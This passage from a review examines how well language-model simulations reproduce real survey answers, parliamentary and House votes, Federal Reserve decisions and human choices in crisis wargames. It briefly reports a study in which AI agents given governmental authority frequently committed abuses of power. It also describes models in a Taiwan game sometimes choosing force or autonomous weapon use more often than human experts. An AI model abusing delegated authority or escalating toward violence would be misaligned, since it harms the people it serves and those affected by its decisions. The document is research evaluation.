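The correlation here is between simulated and real answers across individuals. It averaged 0.2 for the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested on new studies. At that level, 400 interviews supplemented with simulated answers give about as much information as 417 interviews alone (400 ÷ 0.96).

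| Correlation across individuals | What 400 interviews are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 417 |
| 0.5 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,105 |

Seventeen extra interviews would cost about $75 at the prices Verasight reported and would reduce the margin of error from about 4.9 points to 4.8. If simulated answers varied as much as real ones, the best weight would be 0.2, and the corrected estimate in the example would be 54.8% instead of 54%. Using the full weight would add more noise from the model's errors than it removed, so the 400 interviews would give an estimate only as precise as one from 250 interviews alone.

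Gains in practice have been similarly small. Wei and Zhu applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, one of opinions and one of health, and used census data to represent the whole population. For estimates of averages, the best language models increased the effective sample size by 2.8% on the opinion questions and 2.6% on the health questions. Conventional statistical models trained on earlier answers increased it by 7 to 12%. In another application, described by Hullman and colleagues, researchers added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the combined data had an effective sample size of at most 11,275 human decisions.

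Language models are more competitive on new questions, where there are no earlier answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini's predictions of how people rated their own health had a correlation of 0.44 with the real answers, about as good as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people. Combining predictions this accurate with 400 interviews would give an estimate as precise as one from nearly 500 interviews alone.

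These small gains are consistent with the 0.85 correlation that Hewitt and colleagues found, because the two figures measure different abilities. The correlation shows that GPT-4 could predict which experiments would have large average effects. The correction needs a model that can predict which people will give which answers. Getting the average right doesn't help, because the correction removes any average error anyway. A model that predicted the effect of a rebate perfectly but gave every person the same answer would add nothing to the 400 interviews.

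The correction also works for treatment effects. The researcher calculates the gap between human and simulated answers separately for people who received a message and people who did not, then corrects each group's average before subtracting one from the other. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when such corrections make experiments more precise, and provide software to help researchers divide a budget between interviews and simulations.

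The alternative is to trust a simulation without correction because it has matched people before. Hullman and colleagues argue that past matches are not enough to confirm a hypothesis. A researcher would have to show that the model had not seen the material in training and that its errors were unrelated to the conditions or groups being compared. Checking the errors requires human answers to the same question, and a researcher who has enough of those may not need the simulation.

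Hullman and colleagues are more open to using simulations to decide what to test on people. A campaign with 50 draft messages and money for one experiment might simulate all 50 and test the five most promising. This should help when some messages are much better than others, but it is less reliable when the effects are small. They cite a study in which a model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

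### Evacuations and focus groups

Officials can also benefit from a simulation without relying on its predictions. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent more than a year working with a university's emergency-preparedness team. The team planned large events mostly by discussing how to improve the previous year's plan. Its members knew about older evacuation simulations but had not used them because they doubted that the models captured enough detail about their situation.

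The researchers built a simulation of the university's graduation ceremony that grew to 13,000 agents, which moved through the crowd and communicated with each other during various emergencies. Conventional evacuation models mostly treat a crowd as a physical problem of exits and bottlenecks, but the team also had to decide how to word announcements and where to put volunteers, and those decisions depend on whom people listen to. The simulation influenced volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure plans.

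Li and colleagues say it did this without producing forecasts. They recommend starting with scenarios that officials can check against reality, since the team distrusted the simulation at first. They also found that early, imperfect versions were useful because they prompted officials to share unwritten knowledge about roles and relationships. They advise developing the simulation and the policy together, because each changes what officials want from the other.

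The team decided to use the results, which is good evidence that its members found the simulation helpful but much weaker evidence that an evacuation would go better. Nobody can ethically stage a real emergency to test that. Some of the benefit may have come from spending a year discussing evacuation plans with outsiders who asked detailed questions.

Political campaigns are more tempted to treat simulated people as a source of facts about real ones. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), describes rules he and his colleagues propose for simulated focus groups. Under these rules, a party should not use simulated groups to learn how voters feel or make sense of politics, because the silences and embarrassment of a real discussion are part of what a focus group reveals. A party may use them to help decide what to do, such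 as which message to try, but only after considering how risky the decision is and how closely the simulated voters resemble real ones. For example, it could use them for internal brainstorming but not to decide whether to enter an alliance.

Novelli ranks personas invented by a chatbot lowest on closeness and digital twins highest. He prefers a synthetic population, which falls between the two and matches the distribution of voters' characteristics without copying anyone in particular, because twins raise legal problems and take more computing. That is sensible, but matching voters' characteristics doesn't guarantee matching their reactions. When Cai and colleagues reweighted the housing answers to reflect the real mix of parties and types of homeowner, the gap between Qwen's owner-renter difference and the human one grew from 0.04 points to 0.11. A campaign should also compare the simulation's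 reactions with those of some real voters, at least for any decision that would be hard to reverse.

Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, raises a different objection in the same interview. Politicians influence which issues the public thinks about, so if they consult an AI about public opinion and repeat its answers publicly, they may change the opinion they were trying to measure. For instance, a party might drop an issue because simulated voters showed no interest in it, and real voters might then lose interest because they no longer heard about it. A later poll would seem to confirm the simulation's results, even if they were wrong when the simulation was run.

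## Can a model reproduce the decisions of a legislature, a committee or a named leader?

Most policies come from institutions, and an institution's rules affect what it decides. Suppose the five members of a committee want interest rates of 3%, 3.25%, 3.5%, 3.75% and 4%. The current rate is 4%, and each member votes for a proposal if it is closer to their preferred rate than 4% is. If the member who wants 3.25% chairs the committee and proposes that rate, it passes by three votes to two. If the member who wants 3.75% chairs instead and proposes that rate, it passes by four to one. A simulation with the wrong member as chair could miss the decision by half a percentage point.

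Because of voting rules, a simulation can predict almost every vote correctly and still get the result wrong. A UN Security Council resolution needs nine of the 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so failing to predict one veto can make the predicted result wrong. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) collects real draft resolutions with both the members' votes and the final result. Parties also press members to vote for bills they dislike, members trade support on one bill for support on another, and some members know things the others don't, such as a confidential forecast.

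### From a public record to a vote

The European Parliament publishes each member's roll-call votes, so it is a good place to test a simulation. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) uses 47 important votes from 2024, with 27,770 individual decisions by 710 members.

They first wrote a persona for each member, with name, gender, age, birthplace, country, national party and European group (the alliance of national parties that the member sits with). To explain each proposal to the model, they used the speeches in which each group's representative set out its position before the vote, because the legal texts were too long and the press releases mostly praised the proposals. They removed the names of politicians and parties and shuffled the order of the speeches. The model read the persona and the speeches, reasoned in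 writing, and then voted for, voted against or abstained. It did this three times for each member and proposal.

Plain accuracy would have made the results look too good, because 77% of the real votes were "for". Kreutner and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. For votes against, precision is the share of predicted "against" votes that were right, and recall is the share of real "against" votes that the model found:

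F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 members vote against a proposal, and the model predicts 80 votes against, of which 60 are right. Precision is 60/80, or 0.75, recall is 60/100, or 0.6, and F1 is 0.67. The weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the three kinds of vote, weighted by how common each kind is. A model that always predicted "for" would have a precision of 0.77 on "for" votes, equal to their share of all votes, and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.87. It would score 0 on the other two kinds, so its weighted F1 would be about 0.77 × 0.87, or 0.67.

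The best simulation, which used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, scored 0.793. Kreutner and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, in which a small language classifier judged whether each group's spokesperson was for or against the proposal and assigned that vote to the whole group. It scored 0.762. This method had the advantage of using information about which group each speech came from, but it needed no personas.

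| Group | Always "for" | Copy the spokesperson | Simulated members |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.615 | 0.711 |
| Greens | 0.768 | 0.860 | 0.867 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 0.909 | 0.903 | 0.924 |
| Renew (liberals) | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.900 |
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 0.762 | 0.823 | 0.804 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.592 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 0.135 | 0.454 | 0.529 |
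| All members | 0.666 | 0.762 | 0.793 |

The simulation scored highest on the socialists and the liberals, but it was hardly needed there, because those groups voted for nearly everything. It was most useful for the groups that often oppose proposals, even though it scored lowest on the two right-wing ones.

The personas helped mostly by supplying the party label. A smaller Llama model scored 0.681 with only a member's name, 0.722 with the name and national party, and 0.728 with all the details. Simulated members of the same party also disagreed with each other slightly less often than the real members did.

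The best model almost never predicted abstentions, which made up about 6% of the real votes. Kreutner and colleagues point out that abstaining is often strategic. A member's national party controls whether they can stand at the next election, while their European group influences their career in the parliament. When the two disagree, the member may abstain to avoid voting against either. A simulated member has no career to protect, and the prompt did not describe these pressures.

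### Voting with the party

The most important baseline for any simulated legislature is to assume that everyone votes with their party. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Yang, Han and Baldwin, 2025) reports two versions of this baseline for another set of European Parliament votes, half for and half against. Predicting each member's vote from their group's most common vote in earlier data was right 65% of the time. Predicting it from the group's majority position on the vote in question was right 88% of the time, compared with 84% for GPT-4o.

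Neither of the two higher figures is really a forecast. One relies on the group's majority, which nobody can know before the vote, although groups often announce a line in advance. For the other, GPT-4o was given the member's own speech from the debate, so it was often inferring a position the member had already stated. When Yang and colleagues gave it only the topic and the member's gender, its accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. That comparison is a little harsh, since nothing in that prompt distinguished a socialist from a conservative.

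Simulations of the US House of Representatives get higher scores. *Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) gave each of 432 simulated members a profile covering their party, committees, district, sponsored bills and 20 past votes. The model evaluated each bill based on what the member thought best, what constituents wanted and what party leaders wanted. Simulated leaders voted first, and the other members saw those votes before casting their own.

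With GPT-4o-mini, the system predicted 91–92% of votes correctly. The best of five conventional models trained on voting records reached 86.5% with little training data and 91.7% with more, so the simulation had a clear advantage only when records were scarce, as they are for new members. When Li, Gong and Jiang removed the step in which leaders vote first, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 80.7%, which suggests that following the party accounts for much of the success. They don't report how often members voted with the majority of their party. In a chamber as partisan as the House, predicting that every member will do so might be about as accurate as the simulation.

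### A committee that sets interest rates

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, has twelve voting members and meets about eight times a year. *MiniFed* (Seok, Wen and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt to simulate the committee, took simulated members through a meeting in five stages. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used three simulated members, each representing a type of real policymaker, and correctly predicted 15 of the 16 decisions made in 2023 and 2024. Always predicting no change would have been right for nine of the 16.

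With only 16 meetings, a 95% confidence interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 70% to nearly 100%. The agents also saw probabilities derived from futures prices, which reflect traders' bets on what the committee will do. Hou and colleagues compare their system with statistical models and MiniFed, but not with the obvious baseline of picking the outcome with the highest market probability. The simulated debate may have added little to the market's forecast.

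In *FOMC In Silico*, the most thorough simulation of the committee, Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) replayed 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. They built a persona for each voting member from biographies, past policy leanings and recent speeches, and gave every member the economic data available at the time. Each simulated member first formed a private view. The chair opened the meeting without naming a rate, and the members discussed the economy, with junior members speaking first so that senior ones would not sway them. In a second round, members stated their preferred rates. The chair then proposed a rate, with the option to revise it if enough members were uncomfortable, and called a vote.

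The simulation's average error was 8.3 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point), and it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise, fall or stay the same in 91% of meetings. In the 74 meetings where the committee changed the rate, its average error was 12.8 basis points, against 37 for a forecast of no change. A no-change forecast is right in the other 144 meetings, so its average error over all 218 is about 12.6 basis points. The simulation did better overall, but its average error was about 6 basis points in the meetings where the committee left the rate unchanged. Kazinnik and Sinclair also compare the simulation with a simple formula for setting rates and a statistical model of voting. As with FedSight AI, the market's forecast would be a harder test.

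Combining the members' individual views by formula predicted the rate as accurately as simulating their discussion. Removing the discussion raised the number of dissenting votes by about 40%, so the discussion's main effect was to produce agreement.

Kazinnik and Sinclair then simulated conditions that the real committee hasn't faced. When a president privately demanded a particular rate from the chair, the other members outvoted the chair. When the president made the demand publicly, the members' own preferred rates moved by about a tenth of what the president asked for. In a scenario with high inflation and a weak economy, replacing four of the twelve members with well-known opponents of inflation changed the year-end rate by 168 basis points. The 218 meetings can't confirm these results, because a simulation can be accurate about ordinary decisions and wrong about the effect of a change,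 as the climate experiment showed for individuals.

Other simulations have no real institution to match. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested whether AI agents would follow the rules if given public authority. Models played bodies such as a treasury and a parliament under three invented systems of government, and another model checked the transcripts for abuses of power. Runs with GPT-5-mini contained a governance failure most often under the system labelled "communist" (87.5%), while those with Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so most often under the "federal" one (80%). Vedanta and Kumaraguru warn that these rates do not measure real countries or institutions.

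### From a bill to its consequences

An analyst usually wants to know whom a law will help or harm, as well as whether it will pass. In *GPS-BENCH*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) test how well models predict both, using 1,233 laws, bills and other policies on AI. They rebuild the situation around each policy from dated public records, including earlier events, lobbying disclosures and company filings. A model then predicts whether the policy will pass, which of 34 kinds of actor it will affect (chipmakers or regulators, for example), and whether each affected actor will gain or lose.

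They score predictions of whether a policy passes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on policies that passed and the accuracy on those that failed, so a model cannot do well by always giving the more common answer. For instance, only 14 of 558 AI bills in the US Congress became law, so predicting that every bill will fail would be right 97% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

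A model that read only the bill scored 0.80, and adding earlier events raised this to 0.89. But the policy's jurisdiction alone was enough to score 0.86, because some jurisdictions in the collection pass far more of their policies than others. In a separate test on 329 US bills, where this shortcut doesn't work, two models that saw only the titles scored 0.51 and 0.55. This test gives little sign that the models could pick out the bills that would pass, though a title leaves out a great deal that matters, such as who sponsored the bill.

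Predictions of gains and losses were better. One model considering all the actors together had an F1 of 0.77, averaged over gains and losses, compared with 0.39 for always giving the more common answer. When a separate agent answered for each actor, the score fell to 0.65, and three rounds of messages between the agents raised it only to 0.70.

Separate agents were also poor at judging whether a policy affected them, with an F1 of 0.28, against 0.39 for the single model. A typical policy affects about five of the 34 actors, so answering "yes" for every actor would score about 0.25. An agent that considers only its own interests finds a reason to think almost every policy affects it.

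Le and colleagues also let agents bargain. In a simulation of the 2022 US controls on chip exports to China, ten agents sent each other 270 messages arguing for their positions, and no agent changed its stance. In another version, 13 agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese member. When the instructions required each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Whether the two sides could cooperate depended largely on the prompt, so neither result is much evidence of whether the real ones would.

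Simulated versions of Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed partnering with the other on a US programme to give researchers access to computing power. In reality, both companies contributed, but they and four other firms each made a separate commitment to the government programme. The simulation correctly identified both companies as participants but did not predict that the government programme would bring them together.

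### When the model already knows the result

Leakage is a greater problem for institutions than for ordinary people, because journalists and historians write so much about what institutions decide. The clearest case is WarAgent, a system Hua and colleagues presented in 2023, in which simulated countries replay the world wars. If a simulated Germany backs Austria-Hungary in 1914, the model may simply be repeating history from its training data. The same could be true of a simulated Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis. Le and colleagues group WarAgent with simulations that study how agents interact but don't check the actors against the historical record.

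The usual remedy is to test a model only on decisions made after its training ended, which is called a dated hold-out. Kreutner and colleagues chose Llama 3 because its stated cutoff came before the first vote they tested, in January 2024. But a parliament may debate a law for years. One of their 47 votes was on the EU's AI Act, and the parliament had already voted on its own version in June 2023. A model's training data could therefore reveal where each group stood, even if it didn't include the final vote.

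Stated cutoffs are not fully reliable either. Le and colleagues asked an old version of GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of September 2021, about six outcomes from 2023 or later, and it got four right. Some may have been easy to guess, but its training data may also have included text from after the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much newer model, got all six. A small Qwen model got only one right but reproduced many later events when asked in other ways, so a model that fails direct questions may still have the information.

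The prompt can leak the answer even when the model didn't learn it in training. The House simulation described members using Wikipedia pages from March 2024, but the votes began in 2021, so a page might mention how a member voted on a famous bill. Le and colleagues found that their own summaries revealed the outcome of most US bills, so they used only titles for the 329-bill test. They report a balanced accuracy of 0.96 for a version with many agents, but they label that result contaminated and don't count it as a forecast.

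Another remedy is to disguise the case. When Li, Gong and Jiang replaced the names of members and the numbers of bills with random numbers, accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.8%. Swapping the names of members with opposing views lowered it to 90.1%. The system evidently relied more on the profiles than on memories attached to particular names. However, a model can still recognize a bill from its text. The First World War would be harder to disguise, because a murdered archduke and a chain of ultimatums would identify it whatever names were used, and removing those details would also remove what the governments were reacting to.

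Decisions made after a model's training offer the strongest evidence, and the interest-rate committee makes about eight a year. Kazinnik and Sinclair's model had an average error of 8.2 basis points before its October 2023 cutoff and 9.1 afterwards. The later period contains only about 22 meetings, so a modest effect of memory could have gone unnoticed. But the largest errors came in famous emergency meetings whose results the model could recall when asked directly. If it were repeating remembered decisions, one would expect those errors to be small. The case that FedSight AI does not rely on memory is weaker. Hou and colleagues argue that their agents reason from data instead of recalling results, but economic data from a particular month could also lead a model to recall what happened next.

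Legislatures are also difficult to test because a bill can pass on any day but usually fails only when the session ends, so a test on very recent bills will contain many that passed and few that failed. Le and colleagues found only three failures late enough to be safe from leakage, too few for a proper test. They therefore recorded 68 predictions about pending bills, which they will score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

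### A leader known from speeches

Kazinnik and Sinclair's simulation also includes named people. The persona for Kevin Warsh, whom the president nominated in January 2026 to chair the Federal Reserve, covers his speaking style, his long-standing worries about inflation and his view that current conditions call for lower rates. If the simulated Warsh then proposes a cut, the summary of his views explains most of that result, because anyone who read the prompt would have expected it.

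The scores reported for the committee's rate also don't show whether the model simulated each member's view correctly, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Members' individual votes would be a better test if researchers scored dissents separately. Dissent is rare, so a simulation in which everyone always backs the chair would have high accuracy but never identify a dissenter. The same kind of test should work for courts, because judges in many countries publish their votes and reasons, and new cases keep arriving.

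Public speeches are a biased record of what a leader privately thinks. For example, a trade minister might say forty times that she will never accept a quota, then accept one in exchange for market access. She may have been willing to make that trade from the start, but until she signs, the record contains only refusals. A model that learns from her speeches will learn her bargaining position rather than the terms she would accept.

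Models also misread speeches. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o often mistook criticism for opposition, as when a member complained that a policy was slow and disappointing but supported it anyway. It also took some sarcastic praise literally.

Official explanations have similar limits. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (Lucau and Voicu, 2026) compared the official justifications for 15 Romanian legislative proposals with justifications written by six models. The best three models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5 for closeness to the official versions, as scored by another model. They did well on routine laws, such as those implementing EU directives, but invented plausible reasons for more unusual proposals. Even a perfect match would show only that a model could reproduce what the sponsors wrote, and sponsors may have reasons they prefer not to publish.

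The Federal Reserve offers an unusual chance to measure how public and private statements differ, because it releases members' prepared remarks five years after each meeting. Researchers could build personas from members' public speeches alone, simulate a meeting, and compare the simulated remarks with the real ones. If the Fed released the real remarks after the model's training ended, the model could not have memorised them, even if its training data included the committee's decision.

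## Do models playing a crisis game choose what human players choose?

The Federal Reserve eventually publishes what its committee members said, but no comparable record exists for a war over Taiwan, so the closest substitute is a wargame that people have already played. Only a few studies have compared models with people in the same game, and their headline results differ. In one, the models could be more aggressive than the people, and in another the model was clearly more cautious.

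### A misfire in the Taiwan Strait

In the most detailed comparison, Lamparth and colleagues had 48 teams of national security experts play a Taiwan crisis game and compared their choices with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. These models are long out of date, so the results are a poor guide to what a model would do today. But many of the same difficulties in comparing models with people recur in later studies.

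In the scenario, Chinese militia boats crowd an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait and fire at one of its helicopters, hurting nobody. The ships have a new AI defence system that can choose targets and fire without a human. The players play deputy cabinet officials advising the president, whose priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation. In the first move they can select any of seven orders, ranging from holding fire whatever happens to letting the AI choose targets and shoot.

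In the second move, the president has switched the weapon on regardless of the teams' advice, and it has killed Chinese militia members. Some teams learn that China is moving to take control of the sea and air around Taiwan, while others learn that it has called for calm. The teams then choose from 14 responses, including diplomacy, sanctions, cyber operations, calling up reserves and invasion. Nothing a team does in the first move changes the second, so the game records how people respond to two situations, not how they handle an opponent who reacts to them.

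A single model played all six members of each simulated team and was instructed to be as accurate as possible about how humans would behave.

GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 16 of 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means that a statistical test found no difference in how often people and the model chose an action, but the frequencies could still have differed. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, a gap of up to about 18 percentage points could count as a match on an action that half the teams chose. With more human teams, the test could have detected smaller gaps, and the models would probably have had fewer matches.

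Even a second set of experts just like the first would typically match it on only about 20 of the 21 actions, because a test at the usual 5% significance level wrongly finds a difference in about one comparison in 20. GPT-3.5 came fairly close to 20, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched on only about half that number.

### When every action counts the same

A match on domestic intelligence adds as much to the total as a match on the order to open fire. Suppose one simulation opens fire in 30% of its games, when people do so in 5%, but matches people on the other 20 actions. Another is off by 20 percentage points on ten minor actions but matches people on the other 11, including opening fire. The first scores 20 out of 21 and the second scores 11, although the first would give a government a far more misleading picture of the crisis.

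GPT-3.5 had the most matches, but it ordered ships to fire at Chinese vessels 23 percentage points more often than GPT-4 or GPT-4o did. Lamparth and colleagues also ran the simulation with and without the president's priorities. Adding them made GPT-3.5 open fire 17 points more often, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. It also made GPT-4 less likely, by 24 points, to hold fire unless fired upon. Perhaps both models gave most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives. The human teams always received the priorities, so we can't tell whether people would have reacted in the same way.

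The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects and less aggressive in others. All three more often chose to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also more often chose to let the AI weapon pick targets as long as a human fired. After the misfire, all three favoured raising defence production more than the experts did. GPT-3.5 also favoured calling up reserves, GPT-4 favoured domestic intelligence, and GPT-4o favoured special operations.

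Lamparth and colleagues also gave each team an aggressiveness score, based on the number of aggressive actions it chose minus the number of de-escalatory ones. This score has the same weakness, because they classed 12 of the 14 responses in the second move as aggressive, including foreign intelligence. A team that chose diplomacy, foreign intelligence, domestic intelligence and information operations would score 3 − 1 = 2, while a team that chose diplomacy and an invasion would score 1 − 1 = 0. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players with each other, but the score would still rank the team that chose an invasion as less aggressive.

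Which model looks most human depends on the measure. The table shows how often teams were aggressive in the second move, grouped by their behavior in the first.

| Players | After an aggressive first move | After a de-escalatory first move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% | 29 points |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% | 26 points |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% | 14 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |

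A cautious start predicted a team's next move much better for human teams than for GPT-3.5 teams. By this measure, GPT-4 was the closest of the three models to the human teams, and GPT-3.5, which had the most matches, was the furthest from them. The human figures are rough, though, since the 65% could easily be off by more than ten points.

### Six advisers who agree

In the simulated debates, each adviser typically spoke once, stated a preference and agreed with the previous speakers. The main exception was a brief discussion of the AI weapon's accuracy. Telling the models that the players had to debate until they agreed made no difference. One model wrote all six parts in a single text, which probably contributed to the lack of debate. Lamparth and colleagues thought GPT-4's discussions were better than GPT-3.5's and expected later models to improve further.

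When the models wrote longer discussions, they chose more aggressive actions, which brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts but took GPT-4o past them. They also chose more actions in total, which moved all three further from the experts. Lamparth and colleagues chose a length of about 1,050 words per move after seeing these results, so the match with people may look slightly better than if they had fixed the length in advance.

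The models' choices did not change significantly when players were labelled pacifists or sociopaths, or when their age, gender or professional background varied. Such a simulation is therefore unlikely to capture the differences between two defence ministers.

Newer models respond to at least some facts about whom they are playing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tested eight leading models on nuclear policy scenarios written by experts. The models' choices depended more on which state they represented than on sentences urging a nuclear strike. This is encouraging, but a country is a much broader category than a person. The study also had no human players for comparison, so it can't show whether the differences between states were realistic.

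### Six newer models and a class of students

Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models with students who had played four simulations in US graduate courses. Three dealt with tensions in the Middle East, the Arctic and the Taiwan Strait, and the fourth with an American wildfire. Each group of students played one actor, such as Qatar, Russia or the Red Cross. In each round, the group picked one economic, one security and one political action from menus of three to six options. The wildfire simulation had one round and the others had two.

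The table shows how often each model picked exactly the same option as the students.

| Model | Round one (63 choices) | Round two (45 choices) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

Picking at random would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, depending on the number of options. The top four models did clearly better than that in round one, but no model clearly did in round two. With so few choices, each second-round score is uncertain by more than ten points in either direction, so the ranking of the models in that round means little.

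Exact matching is also a harsh test because it ignores how far apart two choices are. In the Taiwan simulation, the students playing the United States began with sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party. Gemini cut exports of semiconductor technology to China by 10%, and Grok cut them by 50%. Both count as complete misses, as would a total ban. Unlike the count of matches in Lamparth and colleagues' game, which could hide a serious difference, this measure can make a small one look serious.

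The models agreed slightly more with each other than with the students. Solopova and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by luck:

α = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Alpha was 0.41 for the six models alone and 0.39 with the students included. This small drop understates how much less the models agreed with the students than with each other, because the six models form 15 pairs and adding the students creates only six more. If alpha behaves roughly like an average over pairs, agreement between a model and the students was about 0.34. Models from different companies seem to share some tendencies, as they did in Verasight's synthetic polls.

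The models also gave similar explanations. GPT-4o classified between 34% and 38% of each model's explanations as resting mainly on strategic stability and de-escalation. Solopova and colleagues conclude that the models' cooperative outlook may leave them poor at representing adversarial reasoning, but the evidence for this is weak. The stability and de-escalation category also covers deterrence and signals to an adversary, so it would fit a threat as well as a concession. People checked only some of GPT-4o's classifications, and the study does not compare the models' explanations with the students' own reasons.

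### Why agreement falls in the second round

Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people start from similar rules of thumb and then update their strategies differently. That may be true, but the study would probably have produced a drop even if it weren't.

The simplest reason is that early differences compound. If a model matches 54% of the students' choices, it will match all three of an actor's first-round choices only about 16% of the time (0.54³), assuming the choices are independent. The rest of the time, its country enters the second round with a different history from the students' version. A government that has just halved its chip exports faces a different decision from one that has sanctioned a few officials, so even two players who think the same way could choose differently in the second round.

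The students also knew more when they chose their second moves, because they had heard and discussed the results of the first round. Under the published prompt, a model had to give both rounds of moves for every actor in a single answer, so it chose China's second move without being told how anyone had responded to the first. It also played a think-tank analyst making decisions for all the governments, so it didn't have to guess any rival's plans. Unlike the prompt in the Taiwan game, this one didn't include an instruction to predict what people would do.

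All six models chose significantly more severe actions in the second round, even though nobody had told them of any provocation between rounds. Perhaps a model that writes both rounds at once treats the second as the next part of a story. The students' choices also became more severe, so the menus or the scenarios may have caused the increase in both groups.

Finally, the second round left out the wildfire simulation, which had the highest agreement and supplied 18 of the 63 first-round choices. If Gemini matched 70% of those, it matched about 48% of the rest, so its drop to 33% was smaller than the overall first-round figure of 54% suggests.

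A fairer test would give each model the students' first round, including what the other actors did, and ask only for the next choice. Repeating this at every round would show whether models respond to events differently from people, because both would face the same situation each time. Letting the model continue from its own choices would instead show how far a whole simulated crisis drifts from a human one. An analyst planning a ten-round simulation needs both results.

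### Two games at George Mason University

No one played against the models in either of these studies. In December 2023, the National Security Institute at George Mason University adapted the scenario behind the Taiwan game so that a human team playing China could respond. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes the exercise. Nine people, including a former ambassador and a former senior Pentagon official for East Asia, played one American council, and GPT-4 played all nine members of another. The China team dealt with each council separately over three turns.

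| Situation | Human council | GPT-4 council |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese vessels surround a disabled US destroyer | Reach the ship, using limited force if necessary | Respond only to direct threats and seek talks |
| China threatens trade routes and jams communications | Launch a cyber operation and threaten to escort merchant ships | Strengthen cyber defences, impose limited sanctions and apply diplomatic pressure |
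| China stops electronics exports and moves troops close to the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu | Impose massive sanctions, escort ships and promise to defend only Taiwan's main island | Raise military readiness near the two islands and condemn China |
| How China responds | Backs down | Seizes both islands and continues its blockade |

In debriefings, the China team explained that it had found the human council more willing to use force than GPT-4. It had formed that view before GPT-4 became more willing than the humans to fight for the two islands, which the humans had decided were indefensible.

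One game can't show that a cautious AI adviser invites attack. China attacked GPT-4's council in its only game, which is compatible with a true chance of attack anywhere from about 3% to 100%. If the real chances were 70% against GPT-4 and 40% against the human council, detecting the difference reliably would take about 40 games with each. The China team was also American, and Jaffer and Jones say it wasn't fully separated from the human council's discussions. It may have judged the humans resolute partly because it had heard them talking.

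The finding that GPT-4 was "more cautious" also depends on the nine people it was compared with. The same recommendations would have looked average beside those of a gentler human council. GPT-4 avoided firing first both in this game and in Lamparth and colleagues' study, however, so the two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest.

A single game is better for learning what can happen than how often it happens. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, which the human players hadn't considered but said afterwards they might well have adopted. The human players drew on the escorting of oil tankers in the Gulf in the 1980s, which GPT-4 didn't. GPT-4 also ranked the goals of only four of its nine council members in the first turn and none in the second, a fault that organisers can now check for in later games.

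A single game can also be useful for the reasons players give for their choices, as Panda and Reddie argue, but in this one only the human players gave reasons. Nobody asked GPT-4 to explain its recommendations in detail, so its caution could have come from the prompt, its training or its safety rules.

In November 2025, the institute reversed the roles and had "ChatGPT 4.0" play Russia against 15 defence attachés and other military representatives from 12 NATO countries (Wolfe 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. When Norway tried to board it, the model sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the UN, banned some oil exports, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. These moves split the allies between those who wanted to press on and those who feared losing the argument in public.

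The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of this realistic, though they disagreed on some points and thought the model too rational. It never made a nuclear threat, contacted another leader privately or took a disproportionate risk. It also made mistakes, such as offering Poland better terms on gas that Russia doesn't send there.

The prompt explains at least some of the restraint. It penalised options that risked NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval or unrest at home, and it described Russia's institutions in more detail than Vladimir Putin's temperament, so a model that follows it should be careful. It is unknown whether the model would have been reckless with a different prompt.

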